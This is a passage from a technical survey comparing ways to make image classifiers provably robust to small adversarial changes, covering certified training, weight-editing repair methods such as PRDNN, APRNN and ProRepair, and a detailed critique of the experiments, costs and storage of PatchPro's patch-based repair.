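Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, and a worse one may exist. Certified training uses a verifier's bounds instead. As in PatchPro, let U_k be an upper bound on how far the wrong class k can lead the right class y anywhere in the ball. The cross-entropy for one picture is

log(1 + sum over k ≠ y of exp(F_k(x) − F_y(x)))

Replacing each lead with its bound gives the certified loss, log(1 + sum of exp(U_k)). Since no lead in the ball can exceed its bound,

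loss at the attack's input ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ certified loss

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, which can fall while the worst loss stays high, whereas certified training lowers the right-hand side and the worst loss with it. If the certified loss for a picture is below log 2, about 0.69, the exponentials add up to less than 1, so every U_k is negative and the ball is proved safe.

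Unlike PatchPro, certified training changes weights that act on every image, so it cannot rely on a bonus for a known label. The weights must separate the classes and also keep the verifier's bounds tight through every layer, which leaves much less freedom to fit the images.

The only network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list with a proven robust accuracy dates from 2020 and has five layers. It classifies 44.73% of clean test pictures correctly, and a verifier proved 32.24% of all test pictures safe at 8/255. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 32.64%, only 0.4 percentage points above the proven figure. But the network misclassifies 55% of clean pictures, more than twice the share that Wu and colleagues' network misclassifies under attack.

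A network with tight bounds can also support checks on pictures that were not stored in advance. Suppose a verifier proves that the network gives one class throughout B(x′, r), where x′ is a new and possibly altered picture. If the attacker changed no value by more than r, the clean original lies in that ball and would have received the same class. The check needs no label or list of centres, but it does not establish whether the class is correct.

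## Provable repair by changing the network's own weights

Some repair methods edit a subset of a trained network's weights until the network provably gives the right answer for a list of inputs or regions. They fall between adversarial training, which can change every weight, and patch modules, which change none. The edited network needs no indicator and stores no images.

The edit is hard to compute because changing a weight also changes which ReLU neurons are on, so the output does not respond to the change in a simple way. Even if the edit is restricted to one layer, finding a provable repair is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

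### PRDNN: separating switches from values

A weight in a ReLU network affects both the affine function computed in each linear region and the boundaries of those regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) separate these effects in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, PRDNN, runs two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output, and each of its neurons is on exactly when its counterpart in the activation copy is on.

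PRDNN edits one layer of the value copy. Because the edit can't turn any neuron on or off, the output for a given input is a linear function of the weight changes. The paper's example is a small network that, for inputs between 0 and 2, computes

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Its output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first input and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let a and b be the changes to the weights on x in the two ReLUs. The new outputs are

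N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a
N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b

A linear program finds the smallest total change that meets both requirements. The solution is a = 0.6 and b = 1.13, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. For a classifier, the right class must score higher than each of the others, which is also a linear requirement. If the program has no solution, no edit to that layer of the value copy can make the repair.

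The repaired network is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and its output can jump. In the example, the second ReLU turns on at x = 1, where its edited value is already 1.13, so the output jumps from −1.6 to −0.47. A patched network's output jumps in a similar way at the edge of a ball.

PRDNN can also repair whole regions. The edit does not move the boundaries of the linear regions, and the output is affine within each one, so constraining the output at the corners is enough. If the example's output should lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, the program needs constraints only at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the single change a = −0.2 satisfies them.

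For an image classifier, the obstacle is finding all the linear regions, which Sotoudeh and Thakur could do quickly only for lines and two-dimensional slices of the input space. On MNIST they repaired 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to a foggy version of it, which required constraints at 16,024 points. Editing the second of the network's three layers took 11 minutes, raised accuracy on foggy test images from 19.5% to 62.4%, and lowered accuracy on clean test images by 2.4 percentage points. With one choice of settings, ordinary fine-tuning on points sampled from the lines gained 60 points on foggy images and lost 3.2 on clean ones, but with another it lost 31.4 on clean images. Fine-tuning also gave no guarantee about the points between the samples.

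A line is a very small part of a robustness ball, and an attacker who can change all 784 pixels has no reason to choose only inputs on that line.

### APRNN: making the network affine over a region

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a method that produces an ordinary network with the same layers as the original. APRNN requires every neuron to have the same state at all corners of the region. The network is then affine throughout the region, so correct outputs at the corners guarantee correct outputs everywhere between them.

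One of the paper's examples shows why repairing the corners alone is not enough. A network with one input should give an output between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two ends gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but the output at 2 is 0.532 because a neuron turns on at that point and bends the graph. APRNN first changes that neuron's weight and bias so that it stays off until 3. It then sets the outputs at the ends to 0.1 and 0.4, and the outputs between them lie on a straight line.

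Changing the weights of two layers at once would multiply unknowns by each other, which a linear program does not allow. APRNN therefore solves a series of linear programs, each of which changes the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones.

This works well for regions with few corners. On a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, Tao and colleagues cut the whole input space into 27,600 pieces with six corners each. APRNN repaired the network in 102 seconds and proved that the repaired network obeys five safety rules across that space. For MNIST, they used regions spanned by seven rotated copies of a foggy "8". APRNN repaired five such regions in 59 seconds, and accuracy on clean test images rose slightly.

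In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur extend architecture-preserving repair to vision transformers and guarantee the repair for each image on a given list.

### Counting the corners of a ball

A robustness ball has far more corners. At a corner, every pixel that the attacker may change is at either the lowest or the highest value allowed. With d such pixels there are 2^d combinations, and APRNN needs constraints for each of them:

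- For d = 2 there are 4 corners.
- For d = 16 there are 65,536. With ten classes, the right class has to beat nine others at each corner, which takes 589,824 constraints, and further constraints have to fix the neurons' states.
- For d = 784, all the pixels of an MNIST image, there are about 10^236.

On a small MNIST network with r = 0.1, Tao and colleagues needed 13,193 seconds, more than three and a half hours, for a region with 16 free pixels. They conclude that this approach is infeasible for full robustness balls.

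For a known affine function, a program can find the worst corner of a box from the signs of the coefficients, as FGSM does. In a repair, the coefficients depend on weights the program has not yet set, so any corner could be the worst.

The requirement could also be expressed without listing the corners, by using the sum of the absolute coefficients, as PatchPro's worst-case bound does. A linear program can represent each absolute value with one extra variable, so each requirement would need 784 extra variables instead of 2^784 copies. This is an inference from the form of APRNN's linear programs; Tao and colleagues leave regions described by their faces to future work. Even with this formulation, every neuron would have to keep its state throughout the ball. At a useful radius many neurons change state, and preventing all of them from doing so would probably damage the network or leave the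 program without a solution.

### ProRepair: moving features into a safe box

ProRepair, which Ma and colleagues presented at the security conference CCS in October 2025, needs neither a list of corners nor fixed neuron states. It is meant for a developer who has already deployed a network, can read and change all its weights, and has found a fault or wants to enforce a rule. The developer needs no additional training data. One threat it addresses is an attacker who alters predetermined inputs, such as particular traffic signs, by at most r in every coordinate. The others are natural corruption such as fog, violations of safety rules, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training.

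ProRepair divides the network into early layers, which compute the features, and the last few layers, which compute the class scores from them. PRDNN and APRNN usually edit the last layers. Ma and colleagues argue that large edits there distort the way the network sorts features into classes, which harms its accuracy on other images. ProRepair freezes the last layers and trains the early ones, in the following steps:

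1. **Search for a counterexample.** A verifier computes linear lower bounds on the right class's margins over the region. ProRepair adds up the bounds that can fall below zero and moves each input value to the end of its range that makes the sum lowest. If the network misclassifies the resulting input, that input is a counterexample.
2. **Find a safe box.** ProRepair centres a small box on the counterexample's features and has the verifier bound the margins over the box, using only the last layers. If any bound is negative, it moves the centre to the corner of the box where the failing margins have the best bounds, and tries again.
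3. **Move the features.** It trains the early layers to bring the counterexample's features closer to the centre of the safe box, until the network classifies every counterexample correctly.
4. **Verify.** The verifier bounds the margins of the whole network over every region on the list. If none of the bounds is negative, the repair is complete.
5. **Split.** Otherwise ProRepair cuts each unproved region in half and returns to the search. It gives up when the list exceeds 10,000 regions.

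Suppose the last layers compute the right class's margin as h₁ − h₂, and the features of a counterexample are (0.32, 0.5). The margin is −0.18 at this point, and the lowest margin in a box of radius 0.1 around it is −0.38. Moving the box's centre to the corner with the highest margin gives (0.42, 0.4) and a lowest margin of −0.18. A second move gives (0.52, 0.3) and a lowest margin of 0.02, so this box is safe. Training then has to change the early layers so that the same image produces features inside the safe box.

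Training moves the features toward the centre of the box rather than the nearest edge, because the distance to the edge, and with it the training signal, would fade just before the features got inside. Because the network is continuous, correcting one counterexample often corrects nearby ones too, but only verification can establish that the whole region is safe.

ProRepair and PatchPro use nearly the same score to choose where to cut, but ProRepair takes the absolute values of the slopes, which avoids the sign problem in PatchPro's printed formula.

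Nothing in the training loss preserves accuracy on other images. The early layers start from good weights and train only until the counterexamples are correct, which limits the loss of accuracy but does not rule it out. If the list contained a single region, a network that gave the same label to every image could pass the verification. Accuracy on ordinary images therefore has to be measured after every repair.

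### Tests on adversarial regions

Ma and colleagues compared ProRepair with APRNN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. Each repair aimed to make the network assign the true label throughout one region around a misclassified training image. Within that region, only the first few non-zero pixel values could vary, by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for the other two datasets. For each number of varying values, they ran 20 trials with randomly chosen images.

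With fewer than ten free pixels on MNIST, both methods did well. APRNN lost at most 1.28 percentage points of accuracy in any trial, and ProRepair lost at most 0.41. With 16 free pixels, APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average and lost up to 20.13 points. Its linear program had no solution in one trial, and it ran out of memory in another. ProRepair finished in less than a second and kept its accuracy.

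On the colour images, APRNN lost up to 7.99 points with eight free values and up to 8.70 with nine, and it failed with more than nine. ProRepair lost 1.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on GTSRB, and took at most three seconds.

Ma and colleagues' running times for APRNN agree with those of Tao and colleagues, but their accuracy losses are larger. Tao and colleagues used the same network design and radius, with up to 16 free pixels, and accuracy always fell by less than 0.5 points. However, they repaired regions around five foggy digits, whereas Ma and colleagues used misclassified training images, and the two teams may have edited different layers or allowed changes of different sizes. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that ProRepair is faster, but weaker evidence that APRNN has to reduce the network's accuracy.

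When the list contained several regions, APRNN could handle at most five free values on CIFAR-10 and eleven on MNIST. ProRepair still lost almost no accuracy.

Ma and colleagues then tested ProRepair on larger regions on CIFAR-10, running 50 trials for each size. It repaired all 50 regions with 20 free values, 48 with 100 and 41 with 160, taking about two seconds or less on average. With interval arithmetic in place of its usual verifier, it repaired none of the regions with 160 free values. A weight edit applies to every picture, so it can't make up for a loose bound by adding a constant bonus, as a patch can. It therefore depends on a precise verifier.

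Even 160 values are only about 5% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and the guarantee does not cover attacks that change the others. In another test, all 784 pixels of an MNIST image could vary, and ProRepair repaired 49 of 50 regions. However, the radius was 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, so the region around a stored image contains no other 8-bit image. The smallest radius in PatchPro's MNIST experiments was 50 times as large.

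ProRepair did much better than APRNN on the collision-avoidance networks, where splitting is more useful because each network has only five inputs. It repaired all 36 networks that broke one safety rule, while APRNN repaired eight.

### What a weight edit changes elsewhere

Editing a network's weights can also improve its accuracy on images outside the repair set, which a patch with an indicator can't do without an allocation rule. Ma and colleagues used ProRepair to correct 100 corrupted digits at a time on an MNIST network with six hidden layers. When the corruption was fog, accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits rose from 23.2% to 81.9%, while accuracy on clean digits fell from 96.3% to 94.5%. REASSURE's patches changed neither figure. Fog alters all images in a similar way, so one correction can help many of them, but adversarial changes depend on the image and the network. The tests on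 adversarial regions measured accuracy on clean images and did not measure resistance to attacks around other images.

Changing the weights to repair some inputs can also lower accuracy on others. When Tao and colleagues repaired 100 foggy digits on a network whose neurons use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, its accuracy on clean digits fell by 42 percentage points. Choosing the smallest edit helps, but even a small change in the weights can change the answers a lot. Sotoudeh and Thakur used PRDNN to correct a nine-class image classifier on 752 photographs, most of which it had misclassified. When they edited the layer that gave the best result, the classifier lost 5.3 points of accuracy on validation images, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 in two fine-tuning runs. They chose the layer using those same images, so the loss on new images may be somewhat larger.

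Patches are also better suited to repeated repairs, because a patch for a new ball leaves the proofs for separate balls intact, whereas a new weight edit can invalidate every earlier proof. After each weight edit, the developer has to verify all the regions again, and so has to keep the full list of them, although the deployed network doesn't need it.

A weight edit is safer than a patch at the edge of a repaired region. With the usual activation functions, APRNN and ProRepair produce continuous networks, so their protection does not end abruptly at the edge, as a patch's can.

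### Repair without a proof

Heuristic methods look for the parts of a network that seem responsible for an error and change them. CARE, published in 2022, uses a causal model of the network to locate the faulty neurons. According to Ma and colleagues, it keeps the architecture and is fairly fast, but it needs extra data, gives no guarantee and cannot repair whole regions. A 2026 method guides the repair with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a result among the parts that produced it.

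*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) records how activations flow through a network for clean and adversarial inputs. It represents each run as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and trains a second network on these graphs to find the nodes and edges that distinguish clean runs from adversarial ones. It then adjusts or switches off some of these nodes or edges while the classifier runs, without changing the stored weights. Repairing a single layer improved accuracy on adversarial inputs by 55% on average, and in some cases switching off one neuron improved it by 20%. Such gains show resistance to an attacker only if the inputs were made to fool the repaired network, since inputs made to fool the original may fail against almost any altered version.

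REGLO also makes provable weight edits, but it aims for robustness throughout an input region instead of around listed pictures. It requires that whenever two inputs in the region differ by at most δ, their outputs differ by at most ε. If an output breaks this rule, its slope must exceed ε/δ somewhere between the two inputs, so REGLO looks for linear regions with steep slopes and changes the weights to correct them. If every class score obeys the rule, a change of up to δ within the region can reduce a margin by at most 2ε. Any picture in the region with a margin above 2ε, listed or not, therefore keeps its classification under such a change, but the rule does not correct existing misclassifications.

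## Measured accuracy, protection and cost of patches and retraining

Chi and colleagues tested PatchPro on seven image classifiers and compared it with adversarial fine-tuning and several kinds of provable repair. The patches corrected nearly every adversarial input in the repaired balls, and the patched networks lost no accuracy on the test images. The comparison gives only limited evidence about retraining, because the fine-tuning used far fewer images than adversarial training normally does and some of the published scores for the retrained networks are doubtful.

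### The experiments

Three of the classifiers recognise MNIST digits. The small fully connected network has four layers of 50 neurons and one of 32, followed by the ten class scores. The big one has 200 neurons in place of each 50. The third has one convolutional layer and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. They classify 96.6%, 97.2% and 98.3% of clean test images correctly. (The 2024 version lists the last two figures the other way round, but the results only fit this order.)

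The CIFAR-10 networks are a VGG19 with 93.4% accuracy and a ResNet-18 with 88.3%. The ResNet-18's accuracy is low for this design, since the ResNet-18 networks that Ma and colleagues repaired on the same dataset started at 93.6% to 94.8%. The two Tiny ImageNet networks, ResNet-152 and Wide ResNet-101-2, are much larger.

Each repair started from 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 known adversarial inputs. Every run was limited to 10,000 seconds on the same machine, which had a 64-core AMD processor, 256 gigabytes of memory and one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card.

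The main comparison methods are TRADES, REASSURE, PRDNN and APRNN. For PRDNN and APRNN, which require a choice of layer, Chi and colleagues tried every suitable one and reported the best result, which favours these two methods. They ran TRADES for 200 epochs with its default settings and kept the best-performing version.

The attack used to measure the defense success rate (DSR) was weaker than usual. According to the paper's 2024 version, each part of AutoAttack ran for at most ten iterations from a single start, while standard AutoAttack runs its gradient attacks for 100. The DSR figures may therefore be too high for every method. This matters most where the patches' protection is not proven, as on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

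### Results inside the repaired balls

The table shows three settings. RSR is the share of known adversarial inputs that the repaired network classifies correctly, and RGR is the same share for other adversarial inputs. DD is the test accuracy lost, and DSR is the share of repaired balls in which a new attack fails.

| Setting | Method | RSR | RGR | DD (points) | DSR | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
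| MNIST, convolutional, r = 0.05, 200 balls | Patches | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 100% | 84 |
| | TRADES | 88.0% | 97.0% | 0.0 | 84.0% | 18 |
| | REASSURE | 100% | 50.9% | 0.0 | 0% | 1,826 |
| | PRDNN | 100% | 79.8% | 1.0 | 0% | 19 |
| | APRNN | 100% | 62.5% | 0.0 | 3.0% | 183 |
| MNIST, big, r = 0.1, 200 balls | Patches | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 100% | 75 |
| | TRADES | 15.5% | 22.5% | 0.7 | 6.0% | 23 |
| | REASSURE | 100% | 2.5% | 0.0 | 0% | 6,801 |
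| | PRDNN | 100% | 49.6% | 6.1 | 0% | 446 |
| | APRNN | 100% | 46.8% | 27.7 | 0% | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19, r = 8/255, 1,000 balls | Patches | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 100% | 5,436 |
| | TRADES | 95.8% | 98.9% | 8.3 | 0% | 807 |
| | APRNN | 100% | 70.7% | 82.1 | 0% | 7,787 |

PRDNN did not finish the last setting, and REASSURE was not part of the CIFAR-10 comparison.

REASSURE, PRDNN and APRNN corrected every known input in the runs they finished here, but nearly every ball around those inputs still contained another adversarial input. In these experiments they received a list of points to repair, whereas PatchPro's training covers a region around each point. Their guarantees didn't extend to the rest of the ball, so their low DSR doesn't contradict those guarantees.

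Weight edits could also greatly reduce accuracy. On VGG19, APRNN's repair of 1,000 inputs left an accuracy of 11.3%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. On the small MNIST network, most APRNN runs with 200 or more known inputs corrected none of them and still lowered accuracy by at least 54 points. A provable method should either correct every known input or report that it found no solution, so the numerical computation probably went wrong in these runs.

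On the convolutional MNIST network, TRADES protected 84% of 200 balls after 18 seconds of training, with no measurable loss of accuracy, and the finished network needs no indicator. Protection depends heavily on the radius. At r = 0.1, TRADES protected between 50% and 70.1% of the balls on the same network, with higher rates for longer lists, and at r = 0.3 it protected none.

The comparison doesn't include a look-up table of balls and labels as a baseline. With correct labels and no conflicting balls, such a table would also score 100% on RSR, RGR and DSR without losing any accuracy. TRADES has neither the indicator nor the label at test time and has to compute the class from the altered picture, so the comparison inside the balls is mostly between looking up an answer and computing one.

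### Aircraft networks

Chi and colleagues also repaired networks from ACAS Xu, a family of small non-image networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. In this family, 35 networks break one particular safety rule. For each network, the repair methods received 500 inputs on which it breaks the rule. PatchPro used patches the same size as the network.

Patches, PRDNN, REASSURE and ART corrected all 500 inputs in every network. Patches and ART also corrected all of another 5,000 inputs that had broken the rule. On a separate test set, patches changed none of the original network's answers, while ART changed 5.2% of them on average. ART was slightly faster, taking 17 seconds per network compared with 21 for patches.

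ART, which retrains all the weights against a verifier, performs nearly as well as patching here and uses no indicator. But each of these networks has only five inputs. On MNIST, which has 784, ART's networks ended up at about 10% accuracy.

REASSURE did very poorly in the same test, where its repairs changed 85% of the answers on the test set. This is hard to reconcile with Fu and Li's proof that inputs far from the repaired regions keep their outputs, and with the negligible loss of accuracy in their own aircraft test. The test inputs may have been unusually close to those regions, or the settings may have been unsuitable, so the 85% figure is weak evidence about REASSURE in general.

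### How much data TRADES had

Chi and colleagues do not specify the data on which they trained TRADES, but the running times leave little doubt. On VGG19 with r = 8/255, the runs took:

| Balls | Time (seconds) | Drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67 | 25.8 |
| 100 | 111 | 18.5 |
| 200 | 187 | 11.5 |
| 500 | 418 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 807 | 8.3 |

TRADES took a fixed time of about 28 seconds, plus about 0.78 seconds for each ball. If every run had also used the 50,000 ordinary training images, the fixed time would have been about 39,000 seconds longer at 0.78 seconds per image, which is nearly four times the time limit. So TRADES almost certainly trained only on the images in the repair list, or on a set that grew in proportion to the list.

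The retraining baseline must also have started from the original network's weights. After the run with 50 balls, VGG19 still classified 67.6% of the test images correctly, far more than it could have learned from so few pictures starting from random weights. The baseline is therefore adversarial fine-tuning on a very small set of pictures. The falling drawdown fits this, because 50 pictures do little to keep the weights near values that work for other images, and 1,000 do somewhat more.

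This baseline is fair for a developer who has the network and a short list of faults but no longer has the training data. PatchPro addresses this situation, and the comparison is equal in that both methods get the same pictures. The result does not extend to a developer who still has the training set and can fine-tune on all of it, as Jeddi and colleagues did.

The time limit would have allowed a similar test. At the measured speed, training VGG19 with TRADES on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 195 seconds per epoch, or a little over half an hour for ten epochs. PatchPro needs about the same time for 360 balls. On MNIST, even 200 epochs on the full training set would probably have finished within two hours. These estimates are extrapolated from small runs and are more likely to be too high than too low, because graphics cards tend to work more efficiently on large batches.

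### Networks that give one answer

On the small MNIST network, TRADES reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 9.8%, a loss of 86.8 points, in 14 of its 15 runs. A network that labeled every image "zero", or every image "four", would also have an accuracy of 9.8%, because 980 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are zeros and 982 are fours.

The protection scores support this explanation. If a network always gives the same answer, no attack can change that answer. The network is right about the balls whose label matches its answer and wrong about the rest, with or without an attack, so its RSR and DSR should be equal. With 200 balls at r = 0.1, both were 10.5%, and they also matched in nearly all the other runs with this drawdown.

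The KL term in the TRADES loss does not penalise such a network. The cross-entropy term should prevent the collapse, but it evidently didn't in a narrow network with very little data. A developer who saw an accuracy of 9.8% would discard the network, or try again with a lower learning rate or less weight on robustness. These 14 runs show that one set of default settings failed on one small network, but they don't measure how much accuracy a competently tuned repair would lose.

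The collapsed runs also cast doubt on TRADES's scores for other adversarial inputs. Each ball supplies ten of these, all with the same label, so a network that gives every input the same label should have equal RGR and RSR. With 200 balls at r = 0.1, the published RGR is 5.0%, less than half the RSR of 10.5%. The two figures probably come from different samples or different training runs.

It is unclear what "best performance" meant when Chi and colleagues chose among the 200 epochs. If it meant accuracy on clean images, they would have tended to choose versions that had hardly changed. This would explain the result on the big MNIST network at r = 0.3, where the chosen version lost only 0.5 points of accuracy but still misclassified all 50 adversarial inputs it was meant to correct. But this rule would select a network with 9.8% accuracy only if every epoch had done as badly. If "best" meant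 robustness, a network that gives every input the same answer could be chosen, because attacks cannot change its answer on the one class it gets right. Neither rule easily explains all the results.

### The zeros on CIFAR-10

According to the published table, TRADES protected none of the repaired balls on CIFAR-10 in any of the 20 settings. It protected 97% to 100% of the repaired balls on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

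The Tiny ImageNet result is closer to what one would expect, because even a network with robust overfitting usually resists attacks on its training images. The short AutoAttack runs may also have raised the score, if Chi and colleagues used the same settings for Tiny ImageNet.

The CIFAR-10 result for 1,000 balls on VGG19 at r = 8/255 is also odd because none of the repaired balls is reported to have survived AutoAttack after TRADES training. AutoAttack failed in the balls around 2.6% of the test images, which TRADES had not used for training. At that rate, about 26 of the 1,000 repaired balls should have survived by chance alone, and training on them should have increased the number.

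The same table also gives PRDNN a DSR of zero with 500 and 1,000 balls, although its runs in those settings never finished, so there was no repaired network to attack. At least eight of the zeros therefore can't be measurements. They may be placeholders or the result of an error in the evaluation program, and TRADES's zeros could have the same origin. Alternatively, the rule for choosing the best epoch may have picked versions with little robustness. That would explain a low score, but not why the score was lower on the training images than on the test images.

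TRADES's protection of the repaired balls on CIFAR-10 is best treated as unknown. Its RSR and RGR there are high, but almost any change to the weights can make adversarial inputs generated before the repair ineffective.

### Evidence from other experiments

No independent team seems to have repeated the PatchPro experiments. The closest check comes from Ma and colleagues, whose ProRepair paper shares two authors with the PatchPro paper and tests several of the same competing methods, but not PatchPro itself. In one experiment, they repaired ResNet-18 networks with backdoors, using 50 inputs that contained the hidden trigger. Removing a backdoor differs from correcting adversarial inputs, but some of the PatchPro experiments used the same network design and number of inputs.

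| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 50 inputs | PRDNN | APRNN |
|---|---|---|
| Time, Chi and colleagues | 715 to 732 s | 308 to 581 s |
| Time, Ma and colleagues | 3,691 to 6,419 s | 672 to 1,748 s |
| Accuracy lost, Chi and colleagues | 2.1 to 14.0 points | 1.8 to 5.5 points |
| Accuracy lost, Ma and colleagues | 1.2 to 14.1 points | 0.7 to 17.7 points |

Both papers found that PRDNN was slower than APRNN and that either method could lower accuracy by from one or two percentage points to well over five. The running times differ by up to a factor of nine, so the absolute times are a poor guide to how long a repair would take on another task or machine.

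Tao and colleagues report that APRNN is more efficient and scales and generalises better than PRDNN. Chi and colleagues' results agree for CIFAR-10, where APRNN finished every run and PRDNN finished none of those with 500 or more inputs. On the convolutional MNIST network, however, PRDNN did better. With 1,000 inputs at r = 0.05, it took 549 seconds, against 1,612 for APRNN, and corrected 92.2% of the other adversarial inputs in the same balls, against 63.8% for APRNN.

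In Ma and colleagues' experiment, ProRepair was far faster than either. It corrected all 50 inputs in 1.2 to 1.3 seconds and lost 2.3 to 4.4 points of accuracy. PatchPro was much slower on a ResNet-18, but ProRepair only had to correct the 50 inputs themselves, and protecting the balls around them would have been much harder.

### Repair time

PatchPro's repair time on CIFAR-10 grows roughly in proportion to the number of balls. On VGG19 at r = 4/255, repairing 50 balls took 239 seconds and repairing 100 took 472. With 1,000 balls at r = 8/255, each patch took about 5.4 seconds, nearly seven times as long as TRADES took per ball.

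On MNIST the time grows faster than the number of balls. At r = 0.05, the convolutional network took 14 seconds for 50 balls and 1,002 seconds for 1,000, so the time per ball rose from 0.28 to 1 second. The patches do not depend on one another, so the algorithm does not require this increase. The program may repeat some work for the whole list of balls each time it trains a patch.

On larger networks, patching becomes faster than TRADES. On Wide ResNet-101-2, with 1,000 balls at r = 4/255, the patches took 3,221 seconds and TRADES took 6,976. Every TRADES step runs forwards and backwards through the whole network, which is much deeper and wider than VGG19, and the pictures have four times as many pixels. A patch on internal features needs the full network only at the start, to collect the features of altered pictures.

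That first stage still takes a lot of computation. For each ball, PatchPro runs PGD ten times with 50 steps each and adds 50 inputs generated with FGSM. At two forward passes per step, the PGD runs alone take about 1,000 passes per ball. By comparison, TRADES with a ten-step attack takes 5,400 passes per picture over 200 epochs.

By this count, TRADES does about five times as much work on the network for each picture, yet it was nearly seven times faster on VGG19. The rest of PatchPro's time must go into training against DeepPoly, or into processing the balls one at a time rather than many at once on a graphics card. The patches also took less time per ball on Wide ResNet-101-2 than on the much smaller VGG19. So a more efficient program could probably reduce the repair time considerably, and a developer with several machines could divide the balls among them.

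If the developer has the full training set, fine-tuning time depends on the size of that set and the number of epochs, not on the number of known faults, whereas each new ball adds the same amount of time to patching. For Wide ResNet-101-2, ten epochs of TRADES on the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet would take nearly ten hours at the measured speed, about as long as patching 11,000 balls. Patches would therefore save a developer a great deal of time on 50 faults in a very large network, but retraining would be much faster for 50,000 faults in a small one.

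### Storage

Patching enlarges the network with every repaired ball, whereas retraining leaves its size unchanged. A linear patch that takes f features and returns K class scores has f·K weights and K biases. With the standard designs, f is 512 for ResNet-18 and 2,048 for both Tiny ImageNet networks.

| Network | One patch | 1,000 patches | The network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 55,610 | 55.6 million | 48,862 |
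| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5,130 | 5.1 million | 11.2 million |
| ResNet-152, Tiny ImageNet | 409,800 | 410 million | 58.6 million |
| Wide ResNet-101-2, Tiny ImageNet | 409,800 | 410 million | 125 million |

Sizes here are counted in parameters. A thousand linear patches for ResNet-152 would have seven times as many parameters as the network they repair, and would take up 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. The size of a VGG19 patch is less certain because versions of the network for CIFAR-10 differ. If the second-to-last layer has 512 outputs, a patch is the same size as one for ResNet-18. If it has 4,096 outputs, as in the original design, a patch would have 40,970 parameters.

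The MNIST row uses the smaller of the two patch sizes in the 2024 version, with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 16 neurons. Each patch takes all 784 pixels as input, which makes it larger than the small network, so a full copy of the network for each ball would take less space.

Most of this storage is avoidable, because a patch for one ball only has to raise the score of one known class. For a Tiny ImageNet network, a linear patch that changes only that score would have 2,049 parameters instead of 409,800. A patch that adds a constant to the score would need to store only the label and the constant. Chi and colleagues did not test such patches, and they might behave differently on inputs outside the balls.

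The indicator also needs the clean pictures. At one byte per value, a CIFAR-10 picture takes up 3,072 bytes and a Tiny ImageNet picture 12,288, so a thousand take up about 3 and 12 megabytes respectively, which is small compared with the network. The allocation rule also needs each stored picture's features, which add about 8 megabytes for 1,000 pictures in a Tiny ImageNet network.

### Running cost

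A repaired network has to compare each new input with every stored centre. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 centres, this takes at most 3.1 million comparisons of single values. One pass through ResNet-18 takes more than half a billion multiplications, so the comparisons add less than 1% to the computation. A million centres would require up to 3.1 billion comparisons, several times the work of the network.

In practice the number is much lower, because the program can reject a centre as soon as one value differs by more than r. Two unrelated photographs often differ by more than 8 levels at the first value, and nearly always within the first few dozen. The check still takes longer as the list grows, while a retrained network runs as fast as before.

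The patches themselves add very little computation. Inside a ball, a linear patch on the last layer's features need not add any, because the developer can merge it with the last layer in advance and use the combined layer for inputs in that ball. Outside the balls, the allocation rule runs ten patches, which takes about 51,000 multiplications for ResNet-18, a negligible number.

Linear patches that always run together can also be merged. For features h, two patches A₁h + c₁ and A₂h + c₂ have the sum (A₁ + A₂)h + (c₁ + c₂), which is a single linear patch of the same size. PatchPro's allocation rule picks ten patches from those whose centres have the class that N predicts, so merging is possible when the list is short. If a class has ten centres, or has fewer and the rule takes them all, every input outside the balls with that predicted class receives the same patches, and one merged patch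 can replace them for those inputs. With 1,000 balls and ten classes, each class has about 100 patches, and the ten that run vary from input to input, so the program has to keep them separate.

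## Inputs outside the repaired balls

A new photograph almost never lies in a repaired ball, so the indicator doesn't switch on any patch for it. PatchPro's allocation rule then applies patches trained for other pictures. In the 2025 revision, Chi and colleagues use every patch whose label matches the class N predicts. If N classifies the new photograph as a cat, F adds the outputs of all the cat patches to N's scores.

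The limit of ten patches per input comes from the 2024 version, which ranks the matching patches by cosine similarity and keeps the top ten. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of scores and ignores their size. For example, the cat photograph has scores of 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and −2.0 for frog. A stored cat with twice these scores has a similarity of 1 to the photograph. A stored cat that N nearly misclassifies as a frog, with scores of 4.1, −2.0 and 3.6, has a similarity of 0.07. Patches trained against the same likely mistake therefore rank higher. Chi and colleagues decided not to require the same runner-up class, because a single ball can contain errors towards several classes.

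For large networks, the 2024 version compares internal features instead of scores. The printed formula multiplies the cosine similarity by the distance between the two feature lists and keeps the ten largest results. A centre with similarity 0.9 at distance 2 would score 1.8 and rank below one with similarity 0.8 at distance 5, which would score 4. This contradicts the paper's reasoning that a small distance makes a patch more suitable, so the formula should probably divide by the distance.

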